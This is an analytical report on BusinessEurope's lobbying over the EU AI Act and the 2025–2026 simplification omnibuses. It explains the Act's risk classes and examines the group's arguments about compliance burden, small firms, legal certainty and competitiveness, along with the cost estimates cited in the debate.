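# BusinessEurope's campaign on the AI Act: better regulation and competitiveness

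## BusinessEurope, the AI Act and the EU's drive to simplify its laws

BusinessEurope is a Brussels-based confederation of national business and employers' federations. Since the European Commission proposed a general law on artificial intelligence in 2021, BusinessEurope has asked lawmakers to judge the law by its burden on companies, its legal certainty, and its effects on small firms and on Europe's ability to compete. The law, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, usually called the AI Act, has been in force since August 2024. The EU amended it in 2026 as part of a wider programme to simplify European legislation, which the Commission launched after Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, reported on the state of the European economy.

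### Whom BusinessEurope represents

Business federations from the six founding states of the European Economic Community set up BusinessEurope in 1958 under the name UNICE. According to BusinessEurope's *What we do*, it now has 42 member federations in 36 countries, some of them outside the EU. Companies belong to it only indirectly, through their national federations. It is also a recognised "social partner", the EU's term for the employers' and workers' organisations that the Commission consults on social policy. As a social partner, it can negotiate agreements with the European Trade Union Confederation. That status gives it no formal role in making a law like the AI Act, on which it lobbies as other interest groups do.

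BusinessEurope develops its positions in seven policy committees and around 60 working groups. Member federations name the experts in the working groups. According to BusinessEurope's *Policy committees and working groups*, these experts debate proposed EU legislation and agree on a view of its impact on enterprises. BusinessEurope publishes these views in about 100 position papers a year, and its permanent staff then try to get the institutions to take them into account. Because the papers are written by consensus, they state what federations from very different economies could all accept and seldom show where they disagreed.

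Some large companies also have a more direct connection through a Corporate Advisory and Support Group. BusinessEurope's *ASGroup* (2020) listed 68 partner companies with "an important status" in the organisation, including Apple, Facebook, Google and manufacturers such as Bosch and BMW. The list is six years old, but the group was still on BusinessEurope's website in 2026.

Much of BusinessEurope's case against the AI Act rests on small firms, so it matters how far the confederation speaks for them. On its front page, it calls itself "the voice of 25 million European businesses" and claims to speak for enterprises of all sizes. But Marchal called it "the body that represents large companies in the EU" in *BusinessEurope puts forward proposals to reduce bureaucratic burden of 68 legislative texts*, a January 2025 article for the news service Agence Europe.

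The best independent count comes from Eurofound, the EU agency for living and working conditions. *Representativeness of the social partners in European cross-industry social dialogue* (2023) placed BusinessEurope among the four most representative organisations. Its EU members represent about six million companies, half of them in Spain. These make up roughly 27% of all companies in the EU and employ about a third of the workforce. SMEunited, the confederation for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), represents more companies, about 7.4 million, but they employ only some 15% of the workforce. BusinessEurope's firms are therefore larger on average, though nearly all its member federations also represent companies with fewer than ten staff. Eurofound's percentages imply that the EU has fewer than 25 million companies in total, so that figure makes more sense as a claim to speak for European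 business in general than as a count of members.

BusinessEurope has considerable resources for this work. LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), a report by campaigners against corporate influence, took its figures from the EU Transparency Register, where organisations declare their own lobbying costs. In May 2026 BusinessEurope (entry 3978240953-79) declared at least €6 million a year, about half of what the chemical industry's association Cefic declares and well below Meta's €10 million or more. LobbyControl also counted around 600 high-level meetings between BusinessEurope and the Commission since 2014, more than for any other lobby group. BusinessEurope's register entry of December 2024, reproduced in LobbyFacts' *BUSINESSEUROPE*, lists the equivalent of 31 full-time lobbyists, 18 of them with passes to the European Parliament.

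### How the AI Act works

The Act regulates AI mainly by what people use it for. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the law, distinguishes four levels of risk. The Act bans the riskiest practices, such as social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. Eight bans took effect in February 2025, and the 2026 amendments added a ninth, on AI that produces non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. High-risk systems are legal only if they meet a long list of requirements. Limited-risk systems must be transparent, so that people can tell, for instance, that they are talking to a chatbot or that a video is a deepfake. The remaining systems, which are most of the AI in use, face hardly any new obligations.

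A system can enter the high-risk class by two routes:

- **Annex III** lists sensitive uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. CV-sorting software and credit scoring are typical cases. A provider can escape the class by showing that its system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. A system that profiles individuals cannot use this exit.
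- **Annex I** lists existing EU product laws. An AI system is high-risk under this route if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of one, and if the product law already requires an outside body to assess the product. AI in robot-assisted surgery is an example.

The difference between the two sections of Annex I became important in the lobbying. For products in Section A, which in the 2024 text included machinery, toys, lifts and medical devices, the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly, on top of the product law. For products in Section B, such as cars, aircraft and trains, the requirements take effect only through the product law, when the EU next writes rules under it. Manufacturers of Section A products therefore have to meet two sets of rules at once, rather than the single set that applies to Section B.

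Before putting CV-sorting software on the market, for example, a firm must set up a risk-management process, check its training data for suitability and bias, write technical documentation, and build in logging and human oversight. The software must also reach appropriate levels of accuracy and cybersecurity. The firm then assesses its own product against these requirements, declares that it conforms, attaches the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database. The employer who buys the software has lighter duties, chiefly to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it works. Companies that breach the high-risk rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for SMEs, whichever is lower).

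The Act states most of these requirements in general terms, without specifying, for example, how accurate a CV-sorter has to be or which test for bias is good enough. Harmonised standards are meant to fill that gap. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write these technical specifications at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. Standards are voluntary, but a firm without one must work out for itself what the law requires and be ready to defend its answer to a regulator. Large firms can hire people for that more easily than small ones. CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline of April 2025. *Simplifying EU digital laws for competitiveness* (Marcelin, 2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research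 service, reports that by the end of that year the difficulty of turning the Act into standards and technical guidance had become one reason for calls to pause or simplify it.

General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have their own rules. A provider must document its model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training content. The Act classes the most capable models as carrying "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations is one of them. Providers of these models must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Marcelin notes that the Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, while national authorities enforce those on high-risk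 systems. If a company builds a recruitment tool on someone else's language model, it answers to a national authority for the tool, and the model's provider answers to the Commission.

The 2024 text introduced the obligations in stages:

| Date in the 2024 text | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | High-risk duties under Annex III, and most other provisions |
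| 2 August 2027 | High-risk duties under Annex I |

BusinessEurope's later campaign for a postponement concerned the last two dates, which the 2026 amendments changed.

### How the Commission prepares a law

"Better regulation" is the name of the Commission's internal procedure for making law, though lobbyists also use it as a slogan. For an important initiative, the Commission first publishes a call for evidence and consults the public. Its officials then write an impact assessment, which defines the problem, sets out several options (including doing nothing new at EU level) and compares their economic, social and environmental effects. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, a body inside the Commission that works independently of the departments drafting the laws, reviews the quality of that assessment. If its opinion is negative, the department has to revise the text and submit it again. Even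 after a second negative opinion, the Commission's political leadership can still decide to go ahead with the proposal. Some years after a law takes effect, the Commission evaluates whether it has worked.

The procedure has two gaps that are relevant to the AI Act. First, it binds the Commission much more tightly than the European Parliament and the Council of national ministers, which can heavily rewrite a proposal without a new assessment. The rules on general-purpose models were added this way. They were absent from the 2021 proposal, and the impact assessment published with it does not cover their cost. Second, the Commission can skip a full impact assessment, for instance when it considers a matter urgent, and publish a less demanding staff working document instead.

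In its reply to the Commission's April 2026 review of the procedure, BusinessEurope (2026) complained that the Board's annual reports keep listing the same faults, including poorly defined problems and too little consideration of alternatives to legislation. It wants the Board to be able to stop a proposal. That would give an unelected body a veto, or something close to one, over elected politicians' priorities, which the present rules avoid.

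### From the Draghi report to the omnibuses

In September 2024, Draghi delivered *The future of European competitiveness*, a report requested by Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. Its main thesis is that Europe has fallen behind the United States because its productivity grows more slowly, largely as a result of missing much of the first wave of digital technology. Draghi called for Europe to close the innovation gap, combine decarbonisation with competitiveness, and depend less on other powers for its security and supplies. He estimated that these goals require additional investment of €750 to 800 billion a year, equal to 4.4 to 4.7% of the EU's 2023 GDP.

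Regulation is one part of this argument. The report warned that heavy regulatory and administrative burdens can hold companies back. Marcelin points out that one of its examples was the unclear overlap between the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. The report also recommended more computing infrastructure, better connectivity and a stronger electronics industry, which cutting regulation would not provide.

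The European Commission made competitiveness a priority for its 2024–2029 term. It wants to cut administrative burdens by at least 25% for all businesses and by at least 35% for SMEs, which in EU law are firms with fewer than 250 staff and a limited turnover or balance sheet. Its overall goal is to cut recurring administrative costs by €37.5 billion by the end of the term, which implies a starting point of about €150 billion.

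These targets are narrower than they may sound because they cover only administrative costs, which are the costs of supplying information through reporting, record-keeping, registration and labelling. Under the AI Act, writing the technical documentation for software that sorts CVs would count, but redesigning the software to make it more accurate would not, because that is an adjustment cost. BusinessEurope uses "regulatory burden" more broadly, to include other compliance costs and the barriers that regulation creates between national markets. Because they measure different things, the Commission can correctly report progress while BusinessEurope correctly reports very little.

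The main instrument for reaching the targets is the omnibus, a package that amends several EU laws at once. The Commission put forward twelve between January 2025 and June 2026, on subjects from farming to defence, and estimates that together they would save €14 billion a year. Several are still under negotiation, so part of that saving depends on laws that have not yet been adopted. The seventh package, on digital law, was put forward on 19 November 2025 and contained one proposal to amend the AI Act (the AI omnibus) and another on the GDPR and other data and cybersecurity rules (the data omnibus). The estimated saving from the whole digital package is €1.2 billion a year, less than a tenth of the total.

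An omnibus is only a proposal until Parliament and the Council agree to it. In Parliament, one or more committees draft amendments and the full chamber settles a negotiating position. In parallel, officials from the member states work through the text in the Council and agree a mandate, which needs a qualified majority of at least 55% of the states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Negotiators from Parliament and the Council then work out a compromise with the Commission in closed meetings known as trilogues. Parliament and the Council must both formally approve the result before it is published in the Official Journal and becomes law. Lobbyists can therefore try to influence a text at several stages after the Commission has published it, but a concession they win at one stage may be removed at the next.

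The process can be quick when the co-legislators only need to move a date. In February 2025 the Commission proposed postponing certain duties on companies to report on sustainability and to check their supply chains for abuses, without changing the duties themselves. According to the Commission, this "stop-the-clock" measure, as it is known in Brussels, was adopted on 14 April 2025, less than seven weeks after the proposal. The companion directive, which did change the duties, took until February 2026. The two digital proposals of November 2025 have also moved at different speeds. The AI omnibus became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, while the data omnibus is still before Parliament and the Council.

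## BusinessEurope's argument: burden, small firms, legal certainty and competitiveness

Between 2021 and 2023, BusinessEurope supported the principle of the AI Act but tried to narrow what the law would cover. Once the law was in force, BusinessEurope turned to deadlines and overlaps with other laws, and by 2026 it wanted to change how the EU makes laws in general.

### From the 2021 proposal to general-purpose models

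Six months after the Commission proposed the Act, BusinessEurope's *The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act)* (2021) welcomed the risk-based approach and shared the aim of making AI safe, lawful and compatible with fundamental rights. But it called the proposed definition of AI too broad. That definition included statistical methods and hand-written rules, so it could have covered fairly ordinary business software. BusinessEurope preferred a definition from the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, limited to systems that display intelligent behaviour and act with some autonomy.

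BusinessEurope also wanted high-risk rules only where there was a clear gap in existing law. EU law already regulates the safety of lifts, for example, so the Commission would first have to show what that law fails to cover when a lift contains AI. BusinessEurope accepted that some of the sensitive uses in Annex III need special requirements, but asked for objective criteria to separate them from harmless uses in the same areas. It wanted the proposal to be stricter on regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test AI under a regulator's supervision. It argued that these should be an obligation (presumably on governments) and should give SMEs effective access.

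In November 2022, as national ministers prepared their negotiating position, BusinessEurope (2022) praised the Council for a narrower definition of AI based on autonomy. It objected to the Council's plan to cover general-purpose AI, which the Commission had left out of its proposal. If risk depends on use, a system with no particular use has no obvious risk level, so broad rules for such systems seemed to contradict the law's logic. BusinessEurope warned that Europe could lose access to general-purpose systems in high-risk areas and asked for a full impact assessment.

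A year later the negotiations were almost over, and the co-legislators were discussing special duties for models with "systemic risk". In *The AI Act's Final Stretch* (2023), a statement dated 29 November, BusinessEurope complained that these ideas had appeared abruptly and with little consultation. It predicted that most AI developers and users would be unable to comply, and asked the co-legislators to agree on definitions before discussing obligations. It also thought the term "systemic risk" would add to the confusion, because the draft already used "risk", "serious risk" and "significant risk".

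The statement insisted that the context of use should determine the safety requirements, but it also asked for a duty to give the next company in the value chain the information it needs to comply. These requests are in some tension. A firm that builds a recruitment tool on another company's language model cannot document how that model was trained, so the model's provider must do some work before anyone knows what the model will be used for. BusinessEurope accepted a duty to pass on information but was wary of much broader duties.

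According to a footnote, Confindustria, Italy's main industry federation, had found no common position among its members on these issues. This is rare evidence that European business was not united on general-purpose models. The footnote doesn't explain the disagreement, but one possible reason is that companies that buy models benefit from duties on the companies that sell them.

### Four strands of one argument

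In its argument about burden, BusinessEurope assumes that time and money a company spends on compliance cannot also go to its products. In January 2025 it published 68 proposals under the title *Reducing regulatory burden to restore the EU's competitive edge*. It stressed that reporting is only a fraction of the cost of regulation and concluded that the EU needs a target for regulatory burden as a whole. According to figures it cited, whose reliability is a separate question, more than 60% of companies see regulation as an obstacle to investment.

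Few people would dispute the premise, but the conclusion depends on how large the costs are. BusinessEurope estimated such costs for some other laws, including about €200,000 extra for each pesticide dossier that companies must submit in a particular software format. It gave no estimate for any AI Act obligation, either in January or in its longer digital list that July.

Small firms matter to the argument because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A company with ten employees has to understand the same law as a company with ten thousand, but has fewer sales to spread the cost over. In the podcast episode *Navigating Europe's digital rulebook*, BusinessEurope's senior adviser Svetlana Stoilova said that smaller businesses find the complexity especially hard to navigate. Burdens can also reach them indirectly. In its July 2025 list, *Simplifying the EU digital rulebook*, BusinessEurope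 described how companies covered by EU cybersecurity law each send suppliers their own questionnaire, so a small supplier may have to answer several versions.

BusinessEurope's requests imply that if burdens spread in this way, exempting small firms is not enough and the EU should simplify the rules for everyone. None of the AI Act changes it sought in July 2025 was only for SMEs, so large companies would benefit from reforms that it justifies partly by the needs of small ones.

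Legal certainty is distinct from burden, since even a lenient rule can be vague. BusinessEurope's argument is that manufacturers design products long before they sell them and need to know at that stage what the law will require. Its examples of uncertainty included differing definitions of "product" across EU laws and inconsistent definitions of "substantial modification" in the AI Act, the Machinery Regulation and the Cyber Resilience Act (on the security of digital products). Energy companies also had a timing problem. The AI Act treats safety components of critical infrastructure as high-risk, but there was no common EU list of such infrastructure, and member states had until July 2026 to identify critical entities, one month before the original high-risk deadline. BusinessEurope concluded that guidance and standards should come first, followed by enough time to apply them.

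The argument about legal certainty is probably the strongest of the four, because it does not depend on an estimate of total costs and even a supporter of strict regulation could accept it. Stoilova argued that unclear rules are also hard for authorities to enforce, so complexity weakens the protection the rules are meant to provide.

BusinessEurope also argued that rivals elsewhere do not bear the same costs and that investment can move. Its language became stronger over time. In 2021 it warned that administrative burden could discourage investment and hurt competitiveness in the long term. In 2022 it said Europe must not lose "the AI race". By January 2025 it could cite Draghi and Enrico Letta, a former Italian prime minister who had reported on the single market. Stoilova later cited an OECD figure that 3.9% of employment in Europe in 2023 was in compliance work, compared with 1.7% in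 research and development.

The competitiveness argument needs the most additional evidence. Companies from outside the EU must also follow the Act when they sell in the EU, so any disadvantage mainly concerns where firms develop and first launch their products. To show that the Act has much effect on those decisions, BusinessEurope would need to compare the cost of the Act with other influences, such as access to capital, energy and skilled staff.

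### When is AI in radio equipment high-risk?

The only AI Act entry in both 2025 lists concerns radio equipment, a legal category that includes phones, smartwatches, routers and many household appliances. Inside Privacy's *When is a safety component of radio equipment a high-risk AI system*, an article by lawyers at Covington, gives the example of a smartphone with AI that recognises distress signals and routes emergency calls.

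Article 6(1) of the AI Act sets out the Annex I route to the high-risk class. The emergency software plausibly counts as a safety component, because its failure could endanger someone's life. The route also requires that product law make an outside body assess the phone, and it is less clear whether this condition is met. The Radio Equipment Directive requires an independent assessor, known as a notified body, to check devices against certain requirements on emergency access, network protection, privacy and fraud. But a manufacturer that fully applies a relevant harmonised standard can assess the device itself. The dispute is about whether the law still "requires" a third-party assessment in that case.

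BusinessEurope says that a manufacturer that follows the harmonised standard avoids both the notified body and the AI Act's high-risk requirements. The Commission says that the software is high-risk either way, and that the standard affects only who checks the device. Harmonised standards are therefore much more valuable to manufacturers under BusinessEurope's reading.

The ordinary meaning of "required" favours BusinessEurope, since the manufacturer has a lawful way to avoid the outside assessment. But its reading has the odd result that two identical phones could be in different risk classes because their manufacturers chose different procedures. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) argue that manufacturers may choose how to demonstrate compliance but not their own risk class. In the Commission's view, the class depends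 on whether lawmakers subjected the product to extra scrutiny, either by a third party or through mandatory use of standards. Inside Privacy suggests another possible reason for the broad reading, that existing standards may not cover all the risks from AI.

BusinessEurope had warned that the Commission's view would set a precedent for other products, and the draft guidelines apply it to toys and machinery. The law firm Osborne Clarke, in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), concluded that substantially more systems may be high-risk than a straightforward reading of the Act suggests. The European Commission says most smart home appliances would still not be high-risk, because their AI is not a safety component. If a thermostat's AI fails, for instance, the usual result is discomfort or a higher energy bill.

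Late standards make the problem worse. In January 2025, BusinessEurope pointed out that cybersecurity rules for connected radio equipment would apply from August, although the Commission had not yet published references to the relevant standards. Manufacturers could wait and risk having to stop sales, or pay a notified body for an assessment that might prove unnecessary. On BusinessEurope's reading of Article 6(1), a similar delay could also make AI components high-risk until the Commission published the reference, which would be hard to reconcile with BusinessEurope's demand for legal certainty.

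In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), who work for Germany's accreditation body, argue that the Act has a more basic flaw because it relies too heavily on assessment procedures from other product laws, which were not designed around the risks of AI. They worry that the classification misses dangers specific to AI, but the same mismatch could also impose high-risk requirements where AI adds little danger.

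The 2026 amendments largely follow the Commission on the disputed point. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) allows makers of high-risk products to keep using self-assessment where product law offers it, provided they apply standards or common specifications that also cover the AI Act's requirements. This implies that a product can follow harmonised standards and still be high-risk. But the new Article 6(1c) excludes products that need third-party assessment solely because of risks unrelated to health and safety. Read literally, it would exclude a router assessed only for network security and privacy, but probably not the phone with emergency software.

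### Three laws on workplace algorithms

BusinessEurope's July 2025 list also covers software that assigns tasks to workers. Suppose a delivery platform uses AI to assign orders to riders. The GDPR regulates the riders' personal data and automated decisions about them. The AI Act classifies AI that allocates tasks based on people's behaviour or characteristics as high-risk. The Platform Work Directive, a 2024 law on people who work through digital platforms, adds rights to information and human review.

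BusinessEurope argued that a platform may have to carry out several impact assessments and explain the same system to workers and regulators in different formats. Because each member state writes the directive into its own national law, some duties could also have 27 versions. BusinessEurope asked for cross-references between the laws, joint guidance from the authorities, and a single risk assessment valid under all three laws.

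These requests would remove duplicate work without necessarily reducing workers' rights. Others would go further by limiting the directive's bans on certain data processing, narrowing its rules on human oversight and ending the duty to give workers the data protection impact assessment. BusinessEurope noted that the GDPR contains no general duty to publish these assessments, which means the directive's requirement adds a protection rather than duplicating one. Its stronger arguments against the requirement are that the assessments are highly technical and may contain confidential information.

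### From 68 proposals to 29

Only four of the 68 proposals in the January 2025 list were in the digital chapter, and only one of those four concerned the AI Act. The other three dealt with reporting cybersecurity incidents, unsafe products sold online, and the late radio-equipment standards. The July list was entirely about digital regulation. Eight of its 29 entries mentioned the AI Act, and it repeated the radio-equipment entry almost unchanged.

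| Subject | January 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI in radio equipment | Commission should change its reading | Same request |
| Critical infrastructure | Common EU list and enough time for certification | Same request |
| High-risk deadlines | No general postponement requested | At least 24 more months for Annexes I and III |
| General-purpose AI Code of Practice | No request | A grace period |
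| Monitoring after sale, Article 72(3) | No request | Companies design their own plans |
| Workplace algorithms | Simpler human oversight and review under the Platform Work Directive | One risk assessment for three laws, and a narrower directive |

The largest new request was the postponement, which would have moved the start of the Annex III duties to August 2028 and the Annex I duties to August 2029, at the earliest. BusinessEurope explained that the Commission planned to publish guidelines on high-risk systems in February 2026, only six months before the first deadline. This is a good reason for some delay, but it does not explain why 24 months was the right length, or why Annex I, which already had an extra year, needed the same extension. In the same entry, BusinessEurope made a request on the Cyber Resilience Act that was more closely tied to the problem, asking for more time only for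 product categories whose standards were not ready.

The Code of Practice is a voluntary document that providers of general-purpose models can use to show that they comply with the Act. BusinessEurope did not say how long the grace period should last. Article 72(3) concerns providers' plans for monitoring high-risk systems after sale. The 2024 text required the Commission to issue a binding template for these plans, but BusinessEurope chose flexibility over the certainty of a common template and wanted companies to adapt their plans to their own technology and organisation.

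### Changing how the EU makes laws

BusinessEurope's demands in 2025 mostly concerned particular provisions. In July 2026, after the AI omnibus had been adopted, it said that the simplification programme had made no tangible progress in reducing regulatory burden and called for an immediate moratorium on new burdens. It wanted new legislation to be the exception, used only when enforcement of existing law, better coordination or other non-legislative measures could not achieve the aim proportionately.

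BusinessEurope also wanted proposals to be blocked if the Commission ignored the Regulatory Scrutiny Board's negative opinion or recommendations. Parliament and the Council would be held accountable for disregarding the Board's opinions when making substantial amendments. This would address part of the problem BusinessEurope raised in 2022 about general-purpose AI.

BusinessEurope wants the Commission to withdraw a simplification proposal if the co-legislators weaken it too much. This threat is risky because withdrawal leaves the old law in place. If the Commission had withdrawn the AI omnibus, companies would have faced the original high-risk deadlines.

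Finally, BusinessEurope proposed five checks that every idea for a new law should undergo before the Commission considers it:

1. Does it reduce regulatory burden, in a way that can be quantified?
2. Does it respect "regulatory self-restraint"?
3. Does the impact assessment clearly show a need for EU action, and does it pass the Board's review, especially on how it defines the problem?
4. Does the legal basis match the content?
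5. Does it harmonise national rules as fully as possible and prevent member states from adding disproportionate burdens?

The first check is much stricter than BusinessEurope's position in 2021, when it accepted new high-risk rules if there was a clear regulatory gap. A law that fills such a gap usually adds some burden, so it could pass the third check and still fail the first. If every check is a condition, the original AI Act proposal would have failed whatever its benefits. BusinessEurope does not say whether a strong case for action could make up for failing the first check.

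### How the reforms are supposed to work

BusinessEurope does not set out in one place how all these reforms would make Europe more competitive. The following theory of change is a reconstruction from its papers, and the term is not BusinessEurope's own:

1. The EU limits new laws, removes overlapping duties and waits for standards before applying complex rules.
2. Companies spend less on compliance and can plan products with more confidence, with the greatest relative benefit for small firms.
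3. They use the money and staff this frees to develop and adopt AI.
4. More investment and innovation take place in Europe, and its companies compete better with foreign rivals.
5. People remain protected, because the remaining rules are clearer and authorities can enforce them more easily.

The examples in BusinessEurope's papers mostly support the claim that its proposals would reduce companies' work. A single risk assessment could plausibly save effort, and an earlier standard could spare a manufacturer an unnecessary assessment. The papers offer much less evidence that companies would invest the savings in AI, or that the savings are large enough to affect Europe's competitive position. The claim that the changes would preserve protection is convincing where requirements are duplicated, but weaker where a proposal would remove a right found in only one law, such as platform workers' access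 to impact assessments.

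## Objections, and the evidence on cost and competitiveness

### Does regulation explain Europe's lag?

BusinessEurope's theory holds only if regulation is a large part of the reason European companies trail American ones in digital technology. In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, argues that it is not. She accepts that the gap is real. European companies make up less than 4% of the market value of the world's 70 largest platforms, and American companies 73%. But she traces the gap to four other causes. Europe's digital market remains split along national lines, which makes it harder for successful products to reach new customers. Its capital markets are too shallow to finance fast-growing companies. Harsh bankruptcy laws discourage founders from taking risks, and Europe has no active immigration policy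 to attract foreign talent.

The timing supports Bradford's argument. Marcelin relays her observation that Europe had very little technology regulation before 2010, by which time Google and Facebook already existed. Strict laws can't have caused a gap that opened before they were passed. Bradford also draws on the economist Michael Porter's hypothesis that regulation can push companies to redesign products in ways that repay the cost of complying. For instance, a recruitment tool with well-tested accuracy may sell better.

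This argument explains well why Europe has no Google, but it is a weaker guide to what the AI Act will do. Even if regulation didn't cause the existing gap, the Act could still widen a future one. Bradford wrote before any of the Act's duties applied, and most of the research she cites on digital regulation concerns the GDPR. Meyers (2025), in *Better Regulation and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, reports that technology companies have occasionally delayed AI features in Europe at least partly because of the Act, though he thinks factors other than regulation matter much more for growth.

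BusinessEurope can also reply that Bradford's first cause is partly regulatory, since its own definition of regulatory burden includes barriers between national markets. That is fair, but it supports more uniform rules, not necessarily fewer. The two sides agree more about the other causes than their slogans suggest. BusinessEurope reported in a press release that its members see access to finance as the main obstacle to private investment in research and development, ahead of skills shortages and administrative burdens.

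The campaign's best-known statistic, that more than 60% of companies see regulation as an obstacle to investment, comes from the European Investment Bank's (EIB) annual survey. The Draghi report took a figure of 61% from the 2023 edition. The bank asks companies to rate nine factors as a major obstacle, a minor obstacle or no obstacle to their investment in the last financial year. The headline figure adds together the major and minor answers for one of these factors, "business regulations". Bruegel's *Simplifying EU law* (2024) describes the item as covering licences, permits and taxes. The figure therefore counts a company that found a local building permit a minor obstacle the same as one that cancelled an AI project because of EU law.

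The 2023 survey is also an odd basis for a claim about competitiveness, because the European Investment Bank (2023) found that American firms were more likely than European ones to report business regulation as a barrier. BusinessEurope would do better to cite the European Investment Bank's *EIB Investment Survey 2025* (2025), in which the order is reversed:

| Share of firms, 2025 | EU | US |
|---|---|---|
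| Business regulation is an obstacle | 69% | 59% |
| Business regulation is a major obstacle | 34% | 22% |

Even so, EU firms named uncertainty (83%), a lack of skilled staff (79%) and energy costs (75%) more often than regulation. Views of regulation vary much more within the EU than between the EU and the United States. Only 36% of Danish firms called business regulation an obstacle, compared with 83% of German and 89% of Greek firms. EU regulations such as the GDPR have the same text in all three countries, so national rules and administration probably explain much of the variation. Danish firms are also among the heaviest users of generative AI, with 58% using it against an EU average of 37%.

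A second popular statistic compares about 13,000 EU acts between 2019 and 2024 with about 3,500 pieces of US federal legislation. The Draghi report includes it, with a warning that the two systems are hard to compare, and Silicon Continent's *How Brussels writes so many laws* uses it to illustrate how much the EU legislates. But only 515 of the EU acts went through the ordinary legislative procedure, as the AI Act did, and another 2,431 were legislative acts of other kinds. The remaining 10,000 or so were mostly implementing acts and other secondary measures, many of them narrow and technical. The US figure excludes all state law and the thousands of rules that federal agencies issue each year. If one counts only legislation, the EU passed fewer acts than the United States.

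A newer count has the same weakness. According to Brussels Report, the German employers' association Gesamtmetall found that the Commission initiated 1,456 acts in 2025, the most since 2010, but 1,196 of them were implementing acts.

The length and subject of the laws are better evidence for BusinessEurope. The Martens Centre (2026), the think tank of the centre-right European People's Party, argues against judging complexity by the number of acts and points instead to their growing length. Bruegel calculated that the average legislative proposal, without its preamble, grew from about 4,500 words under the Prodi Commission (1999–2004) to about 8,600 in von der Leyen's first term. It also counted 88 EU digital laws in 2024, up from 20 in 2011. BusinessEurope has itself produced useful evidence on industrial permitting, finding 169 cases in which 13 EU laws impose requirements on the same issue,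 about one in ten of them contradictory. A similar study of the digital laws would help its case more than any count of acts.

### What does the AI Act cost?

Most published cost figures come from one study, which CEPS, a Brussels think tank, wrote with the consultancies ICF and Wavestone to support the Commission's 2021 impact assessment. They estimated that the Act's requirements would cost about €29,000 for a high-risk system that cost €170,000 to develop, or 17% of the development cost. The provider would also need a quality management system, meaning written internal procedures for tasks such as design, testing and record-keeping. A company without one would pay between €193,000 and €330,000 to set it up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it.

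Benjamin Mueller, then an analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, drew much more dramatic numbers from this study in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021). He predicted that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. CEPS (2021) disputed this use of its work. According to Tech Monitor, the Commission called the estimate "flawed", while the Center stood by it. The Next Web's *Big tech tries to derail EU AI policy* (2021) attacked the think tank's independence, but the numbers have problems regardless of who funded them.

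The "almost 20%" appears to be the 17% rounded up. That percentage applies only to high-risk systems, and only to companies that would otherwise do none of the required work. If one AI system in ten is high-risk, as the CEPS study assumed, the average extra cost across all AI is 1.7%. To estimate the fall in investment, Mueller would also need to know how strongly companies react to higher costs, because a 17% rise in costs could reduce investment by much more or much less than 17%.

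In the press release for the report, Mueller also warned that a typical small or medium-sized company deploying a high-risk system would pay up to €400,000. This matches the cost of the most expensive quality management system plus one year's maintenance. But the Act requires only the provider to have a quality management system, not a company that deploys the software.

These claims were still circulating five years later. Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), in *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, argued for changes to the Act on behalf of DIGITALEUROPE, a technology industry association. The €31 billion figure appears only in the headline, and the article gives no source for the 20% fall in investment. DIGITALEUROPE's own estimate in the article is €3.3 billion a year, or about half the headline figure over five years.

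Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl also writes that a company with 50 workers would face initial costs of €320,000 to €600,000, followed by up to €150,000 a year. She cites the Commission's study for the lower figure and a 2025 study by the German AI Association for the upper one. Her footnote breaks the upper figure into €300,000 in annual operating costs, more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for personnel. At least half of that "initial" cost is therefore a yearly cost, and the €300,000 in operating costs is twice the €150,000 she gives as the yearly maximum.

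A simple example shows what matters most. Suppose a company with 50 staff and a turnover of €10 million sells one CV-sorting system, and that:

- it spends the study's €29,000 on that system every year, which is cautious because much of the work comes at the start;
- it spreads the cost of setting up a quality management system over five years;
- it assesses the software itself and pays no outside assessor.

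| Yearly cost | Already has a suitable quality system | Starts from nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements for the AI system | €29,000 | €29,000 |
| Setting up the quality system | – | €39,000–66,000 |
| Maintaining it | – | €71,000 |
| Total | €29,000 | €139,000–166,000 |
| Share of turnover | 0.3% | 1.4–1.7% |

The cost varies by a factor of about five depending on the company's starting point. For a start-up with a single product, few formal procedures and a profit margin of 10%, it would equal 14 to 17% of profits every year, or 1.4 to 1.7% of turnover. The European Investment Bank estimates that SMEs spend an average of 1.8% of turnover on staff who deal with regulations and standards of every kind, so the Act could nearly double that. However, a second high-risk product would add only another €29,000, and makers of medical devices, one of the groups for which Bonefeld-Dahl speaks, already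 need a quality management system under EU device law. They might still have to pay an outside assessor, which the example leaves out.

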